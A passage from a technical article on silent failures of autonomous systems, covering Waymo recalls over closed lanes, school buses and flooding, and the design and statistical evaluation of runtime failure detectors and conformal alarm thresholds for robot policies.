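| June 8 | Waymo's Safety Board decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| June 16 to 29 | All driverless cars receive new software; freeway rides start to resume on June 25 |
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight more closed-lane events |
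| November 9 | Three more |
| November 11 | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| November 19 | Waymo files a new recall, which covers 4,488 vehicles |

Waymo's report does not divide the spring events between the two causes, and a simple model shows why that may be hard. Suppose the software always chooses the path with the lowest expected cost. Let $p$ be its estimated probability that the lane beyond the cones is a construction zone, $C_z$ the cost of driving into one, and $C_h$ the cost of staying close to some other hazard, such as a truck drifting out of its lane. The car drives between the cones when

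$$p\,C_z < C_h.$$

In an invented example, a planner assigns a penalty of 20 to entering a construction zone and 10 to the truck. If the estimated probability of a construction zone is 40%, the expected penalty for entering is 8, which is less than 10, so the car goes in. Better recognition would keep it out, because a probability of 90% raises the expected penalty to 18. Doubling the construction zone penalty would also keep it out, by raising the expected penalty to 16. From outside, poor recognition and a low penalty produce the same smooth lane change, and no number in the calculation is out of range. Waymo's actual planner is certainly more complicated, but any system that weighs risks against each other can fail like this.

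The events also came in clusters, with five entries in Phoenix on one day and seven in the Bay Area on another. Human drivers make mistakes for many different reasons, but cars running the same software are likely to repeat the same mistake, so a closure that misleads one robotaxi will probably mislead the next. A second Waymo following the first would therefore be a poor check on it, just as five networks trained on the same lopsided data can all choose the blue mug.

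Waymo's report does not explain how the company learned of the spring events. Its committee took up the first entry nine days after it happened, when there had already been five more, and it met the day after the Bay Area entries. The last car received its software update 79 days after the first entry.

The June update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo separately improved its information about planned closures and gave its remote assistants more ability to help cars that still entered a zone. About three months after the update reached the whole fleet, the next series of entries into construction zones began.

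California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) cited two incidents when it announced the freeway ban. In one, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In the other, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Highway 280, and another driver's video of it spread on social media (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The robotaxi briefly drove onto the shoulder during this attempt, according to Rivers. The patrol cars were moving slowly on purpose, but overtaking is a reasonable action for a car that treats them as ordinary slow traffic.

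Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, by Potter, reports that the California halt was the state's second in 2026. The ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn closed-lane events. By the end of November it still had no software fix and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime. That works as long as Waymo can tell in advance which roads to avoid, but it doesn't keep cars out of closed lanes on city streets.

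The spring and autumn events may have had different causes. Waymo attributes the new recall to "unusual circumstances" in which a car may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The June update may have fixed one weakness but left another, or it may not have worked well enough.

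### Hazards detected, but the car drove on

In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars slowed or stopped for school buses with flashing red lights and extended stop arms, then moved off too early. In the United States, traffic generally has to stop for such a bus and stay stopped until the driver turns off the lights and retracts the arm.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces Waymo cars passing stopped school buses to an interaction between two software functions. One keeps the cars from blocking "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses, and had not caused this problem before. The other predicts what other road users intend to do, and a software release dated August 20, 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how it worked. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the way of the bus or another priority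 vehicle, and drive past the stop arm to clear the way.

Each function makes sense on its own. A test that measured only how well the new method predicted other vehicles' movements might have shown an improvement. The error appeared when the car used those predictions to decide whether to keep waiting, and it reported no fault because it was carrying out a plan intended to be considerate. Waymo points out that no collisions occurred and that the sensors and software for avoiding pedestrians kept working during these manoeuvres. This lowers the risk, but the sensors may not detect a child walking out from behind a bus until very late, which is one reason drivers have to wait.

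Waymo's own monitoring found the earliest known case, on September 22, 2025, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour and then drove on. Waymo connected it with the software change only later. Also in September, the Atlanta television station WXIA broadcast a video of a Waymo driving around a stopped school bus (WBHM, *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*). NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17, citing media reports as the prompt (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

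In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in illegal school bus passings and found the cause. The company decided on October 30 to send out a correction ahead of its normal release schedule, and all affected cars had it by November 17, 56 days after the first known event. By then, authorities had issued at least 12 citations. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA's head of defect investigations to Waymo, refers to 19 incidents that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented. The district asked Waymo to stop operating when children were getting on and off buses. Waymo declined without explaining why, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*, but it said it believed its recent software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*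 (2025).

NHTSA now doubts that Waymo's correction was adequate, and in November 2026 it opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to assess the correction and find out what caused the later incidents. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo said all cars had the correction. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of NHTSA, is also examining cases in Austin from January 2026, one of which involved a remote assistant.

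The correction could have reduced violations even if most of them came after it, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months and the later period is longer. Suppose the old software caused 20 violations a month for two months and the new software caused 5 a month for ten months. The monthly rate would have fallen by three quarters, yet 50 of the 90 violations would have come after the change. Still, a correction that fully solved the problem should leave hardly any violations, and Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026) quotes NHTSA as referring to "a large number of reported incidents". The total is not public. Waymo replies that it has received no citations since March, but a citation requires someone to witness or record the violation and pursue it, so many violations may go uncited.

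On April 20, 2026, a Waymo without passengers came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. This response was too weak, and the report gives no reason for it. Slowing is the right response to a puddle, and perhaps the software treated deep water as a deeper puddle.

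This case only partly fits the definition of a silent failure, because part of the system detected the problem. A better water detector would have helped only if it also changed what the car did next. On the same day, Waymo restricted its service at times and places where faster roads were more likely to flood. Its Safety Board decided on a recall four days later, much sooner than in the other cases. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, Waymo was still developing the final remedy, and NHTSA asked it to amend its report once the remedy was ready.

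Another recall from November 2026 involved a Waymo that was following an officer's directions at an intersection when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. A collision followed. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. A human driver in that position would normally assume that the instruction to wait still applied. Claims Journal reports that Waymo had finished updating its cars on November 6, nearly two weeks before it filed the recall.

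### What the filings can show about learned policies

None of these cases is a clean test of an end-to-end policy. In its account of the school-bus failure, Waymo describes a system with separate parts, including a method for predicting other road users, which engineers can change on its own, and features for priority vehicles. An end-to-end network has no such parts. The Waymo cases therefore show that a modern driving system can fail smoothly and without an alarm, but not how often end-to-end networks do so. If anything, the separate parts made the cause easier to find, because Waymo's engineers could trace the school-bus error to a specific change in one release. That would be harder with a single retrained network.

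Only the newer versions of FSD are closer to an end-to-end policy. Tesla released its end-to-end software widely in early 2024, so the fatal crash of November 2023 almost certainly involved an older design. The software versions involved in the other eight crashes are not public, and NHTSA was still asking Tesla for that information in July 2026.

The recall reports are also brief. The standard form has one field for the cause of a defect and another for "any warning that can occur". Waymo left both empty in all three of its reports on construction zones, school buses and flooding, although it gives some information about causes elsewhere in the reports. Because the warning field is empty, an outsider cannot check whether the cars registered anything internally, such as a drop in the software's confidence as a car approached the cones.

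Tesla's crash reports contain even less information. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two October 2025 crashes in which a Model 3 stopped in a live freeway lane with driver assistance engaged. Other vehicles hit the cars from behind, and both drivers died. The software may have stopped for an obstacle that did not exist, which would be a silent failure. It may also have stopped on purpose because the driver was no longer responding, in which case an alarm had worked but the car's response to it was dangerous. The public cannot tell which, because Tesla blacked out the description of events, the software version and the conditions in which the system is meant to operate. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports the same problem in federal records of further deaths.

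According to Claims Journal, Waymo says its technology does better than comparable human drivers and drastically reduces crashes that cause injuries. Rivers cites a Waymo figure of 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers have.

Waymo made these comparisons itself, and they do not measure the failures described in this section. Waymo reported no collisions in the school-bus events behind its 2025 recall or in the closed-lane events of autumn 2026, so these events would not add to its crash count. A fleet can have an excellent injury record and still break a rule regularly, as long as no child or road worker is in the way. Judging whether Waymo's cars illegally pass school buses more often than human drivers do would require violation rates for both. Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses before it decided on the recall, but the report does not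 include the numbers.

It is unclear whether any country has comparable public reporting for robots controlled by VLAs. NHTSA's crash-reporting order applies to road vehicles. US employers have to report deaths and severe injuries at work, including those caused by robots, but the reports need not identify the software that controlled the machine. The OECD runs a general monitor of AI incidents, which lists the construction-zone recall as *Waymo Recalls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis Over AI Navigation Flaw in U.S* (2026). Other drivers, school districts and television crews can see the mistakes Waymo's cars make, but if a robot arm put the wrong mug on a kitchen table, none of these bodies would be likely to hear about it.

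## How a failure score becomes an alarm

If outsiders are unlikely to notice a robot's mistake, the warning has to come from a program that watches the policy. Such failure detectors measure very different things, but nearly all of them turn the measurement into an alarm in the same way. At each moment $t$ of a run, the detector computes a failure score $s_t$ and compares it with a threshold $\delta$. The alarm comes at

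$$t_{\text{det}} = \min\{t : s_t > \delta\},$$

the first moment at which the score exceeds the threshold. If that never happens, the run ends without an alarm. The score need not be a probability. It can be a distance, a spread in centimetres or the output of a trained network, as long as failing runs tend to score higher than successful ones.

### Measuring a detector

The false alarm rate is the share of successful runs that trigger an alarm, and the missed failure rate is the share of failed runs that don't. Lowering the threshold reduces missed failures but increases false alarms. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a random failed run scores higher than a random successful one. *SAFE* ranks runs by their highest score, since one high score is enough to trigger an alarm.

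AUROC ignores when a run's highest score occurs, which may be after the arm has poured coffee into the wrong mug. *SAFE* describes an extreme case. The LIBERO simulator stops a run as soon as the task is complete, while failed runs continue until time runs out. A detector whose score is the elapsed time, $s_t = t$, would therefore have a perfect AUROC of 1. But to avoid false alarms on successful runs, its threshold would have to be longer than the slowest of them, so it would flag failures only after that much time had passed. The experimenters therefore cut all runs of a LIBERO task to the length of the shortest one before computing AUROC.

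Some real detectors have a milder form of this problem. STAC adds up the disagreement between successive action chunks over a run. In the simulations in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), STAC's alarms nearly always came after the average finishing time of successful runs. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), Römer, Kobras and colleagues found that running totals work much better on tasks where failed runs last longer than successful ones, and concluded that these totals detect failures mainly by the length of the run.

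In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) marked the moment each run went wrong. They then tested LogpZO, a detector that scores how unusual the policy's activations are, on runs of π0-FAST. On tasks the detector had trained on, its AUROC was 0.90 for whole runs but only 0.69 for individual moments.

A more direct test compares the alarm time $t_{\text{det}}$ with the failure time $t_{\text{fail}}$. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) define the failure time in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* as the moment when the policy makes an obvious mistake, or when its progress stalls so badly that someone needs to intervene. They count a failure as detected early only if $t_{\text{det}} \le t_{\text{fail}}$. A person or an automated method has to choose the failure time for every failed run, and the choice can be arbitrary. With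 the blue mug, it could be when the hand turns towards the mug or when the gripper closes on it. In *SAFE*, annotators put the failure time at the end of runs that looked fine until time ran out.

Many papers report average detection time as a fraction of the maximum run length, but not all compute it the same way. *SAFE* assigns a missed failure a detection time of 1, whereas Römer and colleagues average only over the failures that the detector caught. With the second method, a detector that catches a few obvious early failures and misses the rest looks fast. Römer and colleagues therefore mark detection times as unreliable when a detector catches fewer than 40% of failures. They also propose an accuracy measure in which a detected failure counts for less the later the alarm comes.

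### Setting the threshold

Developers could choose a threshold by hand, but they would not know in advance how many false alarms to expect. Conformal prediction sets it from past runs so that the false alarm rate has a known bound. (A related use of the method is to decide when a robot should ask a person for help.) The simplest version, split conformal prediction, works as follows:

1. Finish building the detector, then collect $n$ successful runs that played no part in building it. These are the calibration runs.
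2. Record the highest score in each run, $m_i = \max_t s_t^{(i)}$.
3. Choose a target false alarm rate $\alpha$ and compute the rank $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Use the $k$-th smallest of the values $m_1, \dots, m_n$ as the threshold.

Suppose a robot has fetched the red mug successfully in 19 calibration runs, and the target false-alarm rate is 10%. The rank is $\lceil 20 \times 0.9 \rceil = 18$, so the threshold is the 18th smallest of the runs' highest scores. If the three largest of those scores are 5.8, 6.4 and 7.9, the threshold is 6.4, and the detector raises an alarm whenever the score goes above it.

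We can rank a new successful run with the 19 old ones, from lowest to highest peak score. If the new run is no different in kind from the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places. It exceeds the threshold only if it comes 19th or 20th, which has a 2 in 20, or 10%, chance of happening. This result does not depend on the shape of the score's distribution or the quality of the detector.

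A 10% target needs at least nine calibration runs, and a 1% target at least 99. With fewer, the rank is larger than $n$, and the only threshold that satisfies the bound never triggers an alarm. Römer and colleagues used targets from 1 to 10% but had ten successful runs for each of their two real-robot tasks, which by the formula support only the 10% target. They also trained part of their detector on the calibration runs. They note that their proof requires separate sets, but report that sharing one set worked well in practice.

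A common shortcut is to take the 90% quantile of the calibration scores without the "+1" in the formula. With ten runs, that is the 9th smallest value instead of the 10th, and the expected false alarm rate is 2 in 11, or 18%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses an uncorrected quantile, so it treats its target as approximate.

### A threshold that changes during the run

A single threshold has to tolerate the most difficult moment of a normal run. If scores usually rise when the gripper closes, a threshold high enough for the grasp may miss an unusual score during the reach. Many detectors therefore use a band that follows the normal course of the score. *Foresight* (2026) gives the formulas. From successful runs, it computes the average score $\mu_t$ at each moment and a typical deviation $\sigma_t$. Each calibration run then gets a single number, its largest excess over the average, measured in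 typical deviations:

$$R_i = \max_t \frac{s_t^{(i)} - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}.$$

If $\hat q$ is the $(1-\alpha)$ quantile of these numbers, the threshold at time $t$ is

$$\delta_t = \mu_t + \hat q\,\sigma_t.$$

For example, suppose the score averages 2 during the reach, with a typical deviation of 0.5, and 5 during the grasp, with a typical deviation of 1. With $\hat q = 3$, the threshold is 3.5 during the reach and 8 during the grasp. A score of 4 therefore triggers an alarm while the arm is reaching for the mug, but not while it is grasping it. For an exact guarantee, developers should compute the average and the typical deviation from different runs than $\hat q$, so they have to divide their calibration runs again.

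It might seem simpler to compute a separate 90% quantile at every moment. But a run offers many chances for a false alarm, and this method limits the risk at each one without limiting the total. If a run had 20 independent moments with a 10% risk each, 88% of successful runs would trigger an alarm. Neighbouring scores are usually similar, so the real figure is lower. Römer and colleagues compared the three kinds of threshold on five tasks, with results averaged over targets from 1 to 10%:

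| Threshold | False alarm rate | Missed failure rate | Detection time (share of maximum run length) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One constant value | 13% | 41% | 0.45 |
| Band | 16% | 28% | 0.47 |
| Separate quantile at each moment | 35% | 9% | 0.30 |

The separate quantiles caught the most failures and caught them earliest, but they also raised false alarms in a third of successful runs. The other two thresholds have a proven bound on false alarms, but they also exceeded the 10% target. The main reason is probably that about 70% of the test runs used deliberately altered conditions, such as blocks of a different size, which the proof does not cover.

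### What the bound covers

The guarantee for both the constant threshold and the band is

$$P(\text{alarm at any time} \mid \text{the run succeeds and resembles the calibration runs}) \le \alpha.$$

"Resembles" here means that the calibration runs and the new run are exchangeable, so shuffling their order would not change the probability of the data. Nineteen runs from one afternoon and a twentieth from the following winter may well not be exchangeable.

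The bound is also an average over all the calibration sets that developers might have collected, as *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) points out, so the false alarm rate from one particular set can exceed it. With 19 independent runs and a 10% target, the resulting threshold has a 42% chance of a true false alarm rate above 10% and an 8% chance of one above 20%. A stricter version of the method, which *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses, also limits this risk, but it requires independent runs and usually a higher threshold. To be 90% sure of a false alarm rate of at most 10%, developers need at least 22 calibration runs, and with exactly 22 they must use the highest score as the threshold.

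The guarantee does not limit missed failures. A detector that draws its scores at random satisfies it, because it raises false alarms in only 10% of successful runs, but it also misses 90% of failed ones. The calibration used only successful runs, so it contains no information about how failed runs score. If a smooth reach for the wrong mug scores like a smooth reach for the right one, the alarm stays off and the guarantee still holds. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* states that no such method can guarantee the detection of failures without failure data or assumptions about the unfamiliar situations.

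Podolinsky and colleagues do use failed runs. Their procedure looks for thresholds that keep the false alarm rate at or below $\alpha$ and detect at least a share $\beta$ of failures before the failure time. With a chosen probability, such as 90%, every threshold it returns satisfies both conditions. If the detector is too weak, the procedure returns no threshold, which is useful to know before the robot goes into service. This happened in 4 to 7 of 14 experiments, depending on the target. The procedure also assumes that future failures resemble the recorded ones, and the two conditions held less reliably on unfamiliar tasks.

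### Why most alarms can be false

A false alarm rate of 10% does not mean that 90% of alarms are right. Take 1,000 runs of a policy that fails 5% of the time, with a detector that catches 90% of failures and has a false alarm rate of 10%:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Successful runs | 95 | 855 | 950 |

Of the 140 alarms, 95 are false, and five failures remain silent. Podolinsky and colleagues give the general formula. If $p$ is the share of runs that fail, $d$ the share of failures that trigger an alarm, and $f$ the false alarm rate, then

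$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f} = \frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.1} = 0.32.$$

An operator who checks every alarm will find nothing wrong two times out of three. That may be acceptable if a check takes a few seconds and a failure is expensive. But people who keep finding nothing tend to look less carefully. If the operator dismisses every second alarm without checking it, about 22 more failures go uncorrected, over four times as many as the detector missed. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* gives a similar reason for bounding false alarms, which is that a system that raises them often is impractical.

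Laboratory tests rarely show the problem because they include a much higher share of failures than deployment does. The real-robot test in *SAFE* used 30 successful and 30 failed runs for each of 13 tasks. With half of the runs failing, 90% of the example detector's alarms would be correct. As a policy improves, a larger share of the same detector's alarms are false. At a failure rate of 1%, only one alarm in 12 would be real. For half of the alarms to be correct at a failure rate of 5%, the false alarm rate would have to fall below 4.7% without any loss in detection.

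### When conditions change

Silent failures are most likely when the robot meets something its training did not cover, and the calibration runs also represent those conditions poorly. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) also lists more gradual causes, including worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in operator behavior. When *SAFE* set thresholds on some tasks and applied them to others, the false alarm rate exceeded the target on three of five benchmarks.

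The effect can be severe on real robots. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* tested two-armed robots on folding a towel that started out crumpled and next to an unfamiliar spatula, and on wiping up a spill with a towel of a new colour. With bands set from ordinary runs, most detectors did worse than under ordinary conditions, and some flagged nearly every successful run. The paper notes that many successes in these altered scenes were slow or jerky, so some of the alarms may have been reasonable. In simulation, bands from ordinary runs still worked well after the camera moved by 10 centimetres. A change in conditions can also make false alarms rarer. If a new camera lowers the scores, the detector misses more failures even though the false-alarm bound still holds.

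The most direct fix is to recalibrate with successful runs from the new setting, as *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* did. This works if someone notices the change and if the policy still succeeds often enough in the new setting to supply those runs.

Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, try to prepare for the change. They add distracting objects, alter backgrounds and reword instructions, then run the policy again and include these runs in the calibration. The method assumes that the deliberate changes resemble the ones the robot will meet, and they say it does not restore the formal guarantee. The benefit of the calibration step was small. For π0 on a real arm, the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, rose from 0.41 to 0.45. Also training the detector on altered runs raised it to 0.54. Flagging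 every run as a failure would have scored 0.73, because failures were so common in the test.

Other repairs keep a guarantee but require more information about the change. Weighted conformal prediction weights each calibration run by how much more or less common its conditions have become. Suppose a quarter of the calibration runs took place under lamplight, and the robot moves to a night shift where three quarters of its runs will. Each lamplight run then counts three times and each daylight run counts a third. This assumes that nothing else has changed and that the calibration data include both kinds of light. The weights are easy to compute for two lighting conditions. For camera images, they would require the relative probability of every possible image before and after the change, and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) identifies the difficulty of computing such quantities as the main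 obstacle to practical use.

Robust methods instead add a safety margin to the threshold. If a change in conditions can raise a run's highest score by at most 1.5, moving the threshold from 6.4 to 7.9 keeps the bound on false alarms. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* applies this principle to groups of robots whose adjustments change the scores. For an unfamiliar kitchen, nobody knows the right margin, and a large one causes the alarm to miss more failures.

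*Conformal Policy Control* also describes a last group of methods, which adjust to changes over time. In a failure detector, such a method could raise the threshold after false alarms and lower it after missed failures. It needs no model of the change, but it needs the outcome of each run. If an alarm stops the arm, nobody learns whether the run would have succeeded. If the arm wrongly delivers the blue mug and the log records a success, the method counts a missed failure as a correct decision and leaves the threshold too high.

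## Detectors that learn only from successful runs

Developers can set an alarm threshold from successful runs alone, and many also build the failure score from them, because failed runs are hard to get. A policy that fails 5% of the time needs about 1,000 runs to produce 50 failures, and someone has to watch and label the runs. Causing failures on purpose would be quicker, but Römer and colleagues point out that this can endanger the robot and its surroundings. Failures also vary widely. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, a policy with the simple task of putting a square on a peg failed in six ways: it never picked the square up, dropped it early, dropped it late, or left it on the peg at one of three wrong angles. A detector trained on dropped squares may not recognise one left at the wrong angle.

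Without examples of failure, a detector has to rely on an assumption about what failure looks like. One common assumption is that a policy that keeps changing its plan is probably failing. Another is that a policy is more likely to fail when its input differs from its training data.

### Plans that keep changing

A policy that predicts $H$ actions but carries out only the first $H'$ leaves $H-H'$ predictions unused. Its next set of predictions covers those same time steps, so a detector can check whether the new plan is consistent with the old one.

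Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, built the detector STAC on this overlap. Each time the policy plans, STAC samples a whole batch of chunks. It compares the old batch's predictions for the overlapping moments, $P_j$, with the new batch's predictions, $Q_{j+1}$, and adds up the differences over the run:

$$\eta_n = \sum_{j=0}^{n-1} D(P_j, Q_{j+1}).$$

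$D$ is a statistical distance that is close to zero when the two batches look like samples from the same distribution. Batches help when there are several good ways to act. If a jug stands in front of the red mug and the policy is equally likely to pass it on either side, two single samples will disagree half the time even though nothing is wrong, but two batches that each go half left and half right will match.

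In a simulated task in which two robots close a box, STAC caught 99% of erratic failures and raised false alarms in 6% of successful runs. It caught only 44% of failures under changed conditions in which the policy mostly failed while sticking to its plan. Agia and colleagues give the example of a policy that confidently puts an object in the wrong place. They use a second model, which analyzes the camera images, to detect such failures.

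STAC is also slow. It took 1.45 seconds per step with 256 chunks, so *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* left it out of its real-robot tests. Römer and colleagues found that STAC's score also jumps during a successful run when the policy commits to one side of the jug, because half of the samples go left before that moment and all of them do afterwards.

Results for STAC also depend on how the scores are added up. On PushT, a task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, Agia and colleagues report a balanced accuracy above 90%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs without an alarm. Römer and colleagues used the same altered block shapes and got 71%. Failed runs are longer, so adding up scores over the whole run gives them higher totals and makes them easier to detect. Römer and colleagues removed this advantage by adding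 up scores only over a window of recent steps, which may explain part of the gap.

Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, avoid the extra samples by comparing the chunk that the robot is carrying out with the next one. Routes that the robot did not take no longer count. Let $a'$ be the old chunk and $a$ the new one, both given as hand positions along three axes $d$, and let $n = H-H'$ be the number of overlapping actions. Their action chunk consistency score (ACC) is

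$$\hat s_t = \frac{1}{3n}\sum_{d=1}^{3}\frac{1}{v_d}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|a'_{H'+i,\,d} - a_{i,\,d}\big|.$$

Here $v_d$ is the distance between the lowest and highest position along axis $d$ in the overlapping part of the new chunk. A small minimum value for $v_d$ keeps the score from exploding when the robot is almost still. Dividing by $v_d$ makes a one-centimetre disagreement count more during a careful grasp than during a wide swing. The detector then smooths the score over time:

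$$s_t = 0.9\,s_{t-1} + 0.1\,\hat s_t.$$

Suppose the old and new plans overlap for three actions along one axis, and the old plan had the hand at 10, 12 and 14 centimetres. If the new plan has it at 10, 13 and 16 centimetres, the average difference is 1 centimetre and the new plan spans 6 centimetres, so the score is 1/6, or about 0.17. If the new plan reverses direction and has the hand at 10, 8 and 6 centimetres, the average difference and the span are both 4 centimetres, so the score is 1.

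Suppose the smoothed score has been steady at 0.17 and the alarm threshold is 0.5. One reversal raises the score only to 0.25, and five in a row are needed to raise it to 0.51 and trigger the alarm. If the robot replans every ten actions, it will have carried out about 50 actions by then. ACC is therefore better at detecting repeated reversals than at stopping the first bad movement. It also needs consecutive chunks to overlap, so it cannot work on a robot that carries out every chunk to the end.

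### Inputs unlike the training data

Novelty detectors look at what the policy receives, and they can in principle raise an alarm before the motion goes wrong. Researchers tried the idea early on driving networks. Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe SelfOracle, which uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. They trained it on images from normal driving. For an image with $N$ pixel values $x_j$ and a rebuilt version $x'_j$, the failure score is the reconstruction error

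$$e = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(x_j - x'_j)^2.$$

An autoencoder trained only on images of sunny roads tends to reconstruct images of snowy roads poorly. Stocco and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed bell curve for positive numbers, to the reconstruction errors from normal driving and set the alarm threshold where its upper tail begins. In one such fit, the average error was 0.038, and a 1% tail starts at about 0.065. The monitor also averages the error over several images so that a single unusual frame does not trigger an alarm.

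SelfOracle was tested on three driving networks in a simulator, with darkness, rain, snow and fog that the networks had not met in training. It predicted 77% of crashes and departures from the road, up to six seconds ahead, with a false alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions. Since each judgement covered a window of about three seconds, 1% would mean roughly one false alarm every five minutes. False alarms were much more common in bad weather. For one of the networks, a version that caught 76% of the crashes and departures raised 304 false alarms and 149 correct ones. *DeepGuard* (2021) builds on SelfOracle and uses the same pixel-by-pixel error. A monitor of this type could plausibly have helped with the fog and dust in the Tesla crashes. It seems much less suited to Waymo's school-bus failures, because a stopped bus in daylight is an ordinary image.

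Robot detectors usually measure novelty in a network's internal description of the image instead of in its pixels. One method, random network distillation, uses two networks. The first, $g$, has random weights that never change. The second, $f_\theta$, trains on successful runs to reproduce the output of the first, and the score for an observation $o$ is how far it misses:

$$s(o) = \lVert f_\theta(o) - g(o) \rVert.$$

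The output of $g$, which has no meaning in itself, is a target that $f_\theta$ can learn only from examples. The two networks' outputs therefore agree on familiar inputs and tend to differ on others.

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* compared this method with eight other scores in a framework called FAIL-Detect. A new score, logpZO, was the most consistent. It uses a flow-matching model, trained on observations from successful demonstrations, to map each new observation back to noise. An observation similar to the training data should map to a typical noise sample. With 100 dimensions, the squared length of such a sample is about 100 and rarely exceeds 140, so a value of 200 would be a clear warning. Computing the score took about 0.04 seconds per step.

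When the best FAIL-Detect score was picked for each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. Those figures are somewhat optimistic, because a developer has to choose the score in advance. The alarms often came at sensible moments, for example when the square slipped out of the gripper. The paper also notes that the trained scores sometimes relied more on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the images. Such a score would be little help in telling two mugs apart.

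VLA-FAIL measures novelty at the very end of the policy, in the activations from which the final layer computes the actions. A flow-matching policy's activations also depend on the random noise it starts from, so Seligmann and colleagues feed in the same noise sample every time. Only the observation can then change the result. For each position $k$ in the action chunk, they compute the average $\mu_k$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma_k$ of the activations $f_k$ over the policy's training data. The score is the largest squared Mahalanobis distance:

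$$s(o) = \max_k \; (f_k(o) - \mu_k)^\top\, \Sigma_k^{-1}\, (f_k(o) - \mu_k).$$

This distance takes account of which activations normally vary together. Suppose there are two activations, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a correlation of 0.9. For values $x$ and $y$, the squared distance is

$$\frac{x^2 - 2(0.9)xy + y^2}{1 - 0.9^2}.$$

If both values are 2, the result is 4.2, which is a little unusual. If one is 2 and the other is −2, the result is 80. Each value alone is no more unusual than before, but the two normally rise and fall together.

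This "last-layer Mahalanobis distance" (LLMD) needs no extra network, but it requires a single pass through the policy's training data, which took about an hour for one task.

### Requiring one sign or both

Either kind of warning can be wrong, so several detectors combine two. Römer and colleagues' detector, FIPER, pairs random network distillation with a measure of how scattered the policy's action samples are. The sideways spread of samples gives false alarms when two routes round a jug are equally good. FIPER's action-chunk entropy (ACE) handles this better. It draws $B$ chunks for the same observation, sorts the predicted hand positions for each future moment into bins, and adds up the entropies:

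$$s_{\text{ACE}} = \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} \hat E\big(a_{t+i}^{(1)}, \dots, a_{t+i}^{(B)}\big).$$

If half of the samples pass the jug in one bin on the left and half in one bin on the right, the entropy for that moment is 1 bit, however far apart the two routes are. If the samples spread evenly over eight bins, the entropy is 3 bits. ACE is therefore higher when the samples show no clear plan than when they split between two clear plans.

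FIPER raises an alarm only if both of its scores, each summed over recent steps, exceed their thresholds. VLA-FAIL raises one if either ACC or LLMD exceeds its threshold. If each of two scores has a 5% false alarm rate, requiring both keeps the combined rate at 5% or less, while accepting either can raise it to 10%.

In FIPER's tests the difference was much larger. With a separate threshold for each moment, accepting either sign instead of requiring both caught every failure but increased false alarms from 35% to 95% of successful runs. With one constant threshold per score, accepting either sign caught 93% of failures instead of 59%, but false alarms rose from 13% to 57%. Averaged over five tasks, balanced accuracy was 78% for FIPER, 74% for ACE alone and 67% for the novelty score alone. So most of the performance came from the action score, ACE, and the novelty score mainly removed false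 alarms.

### Measuring accuracy and speed together

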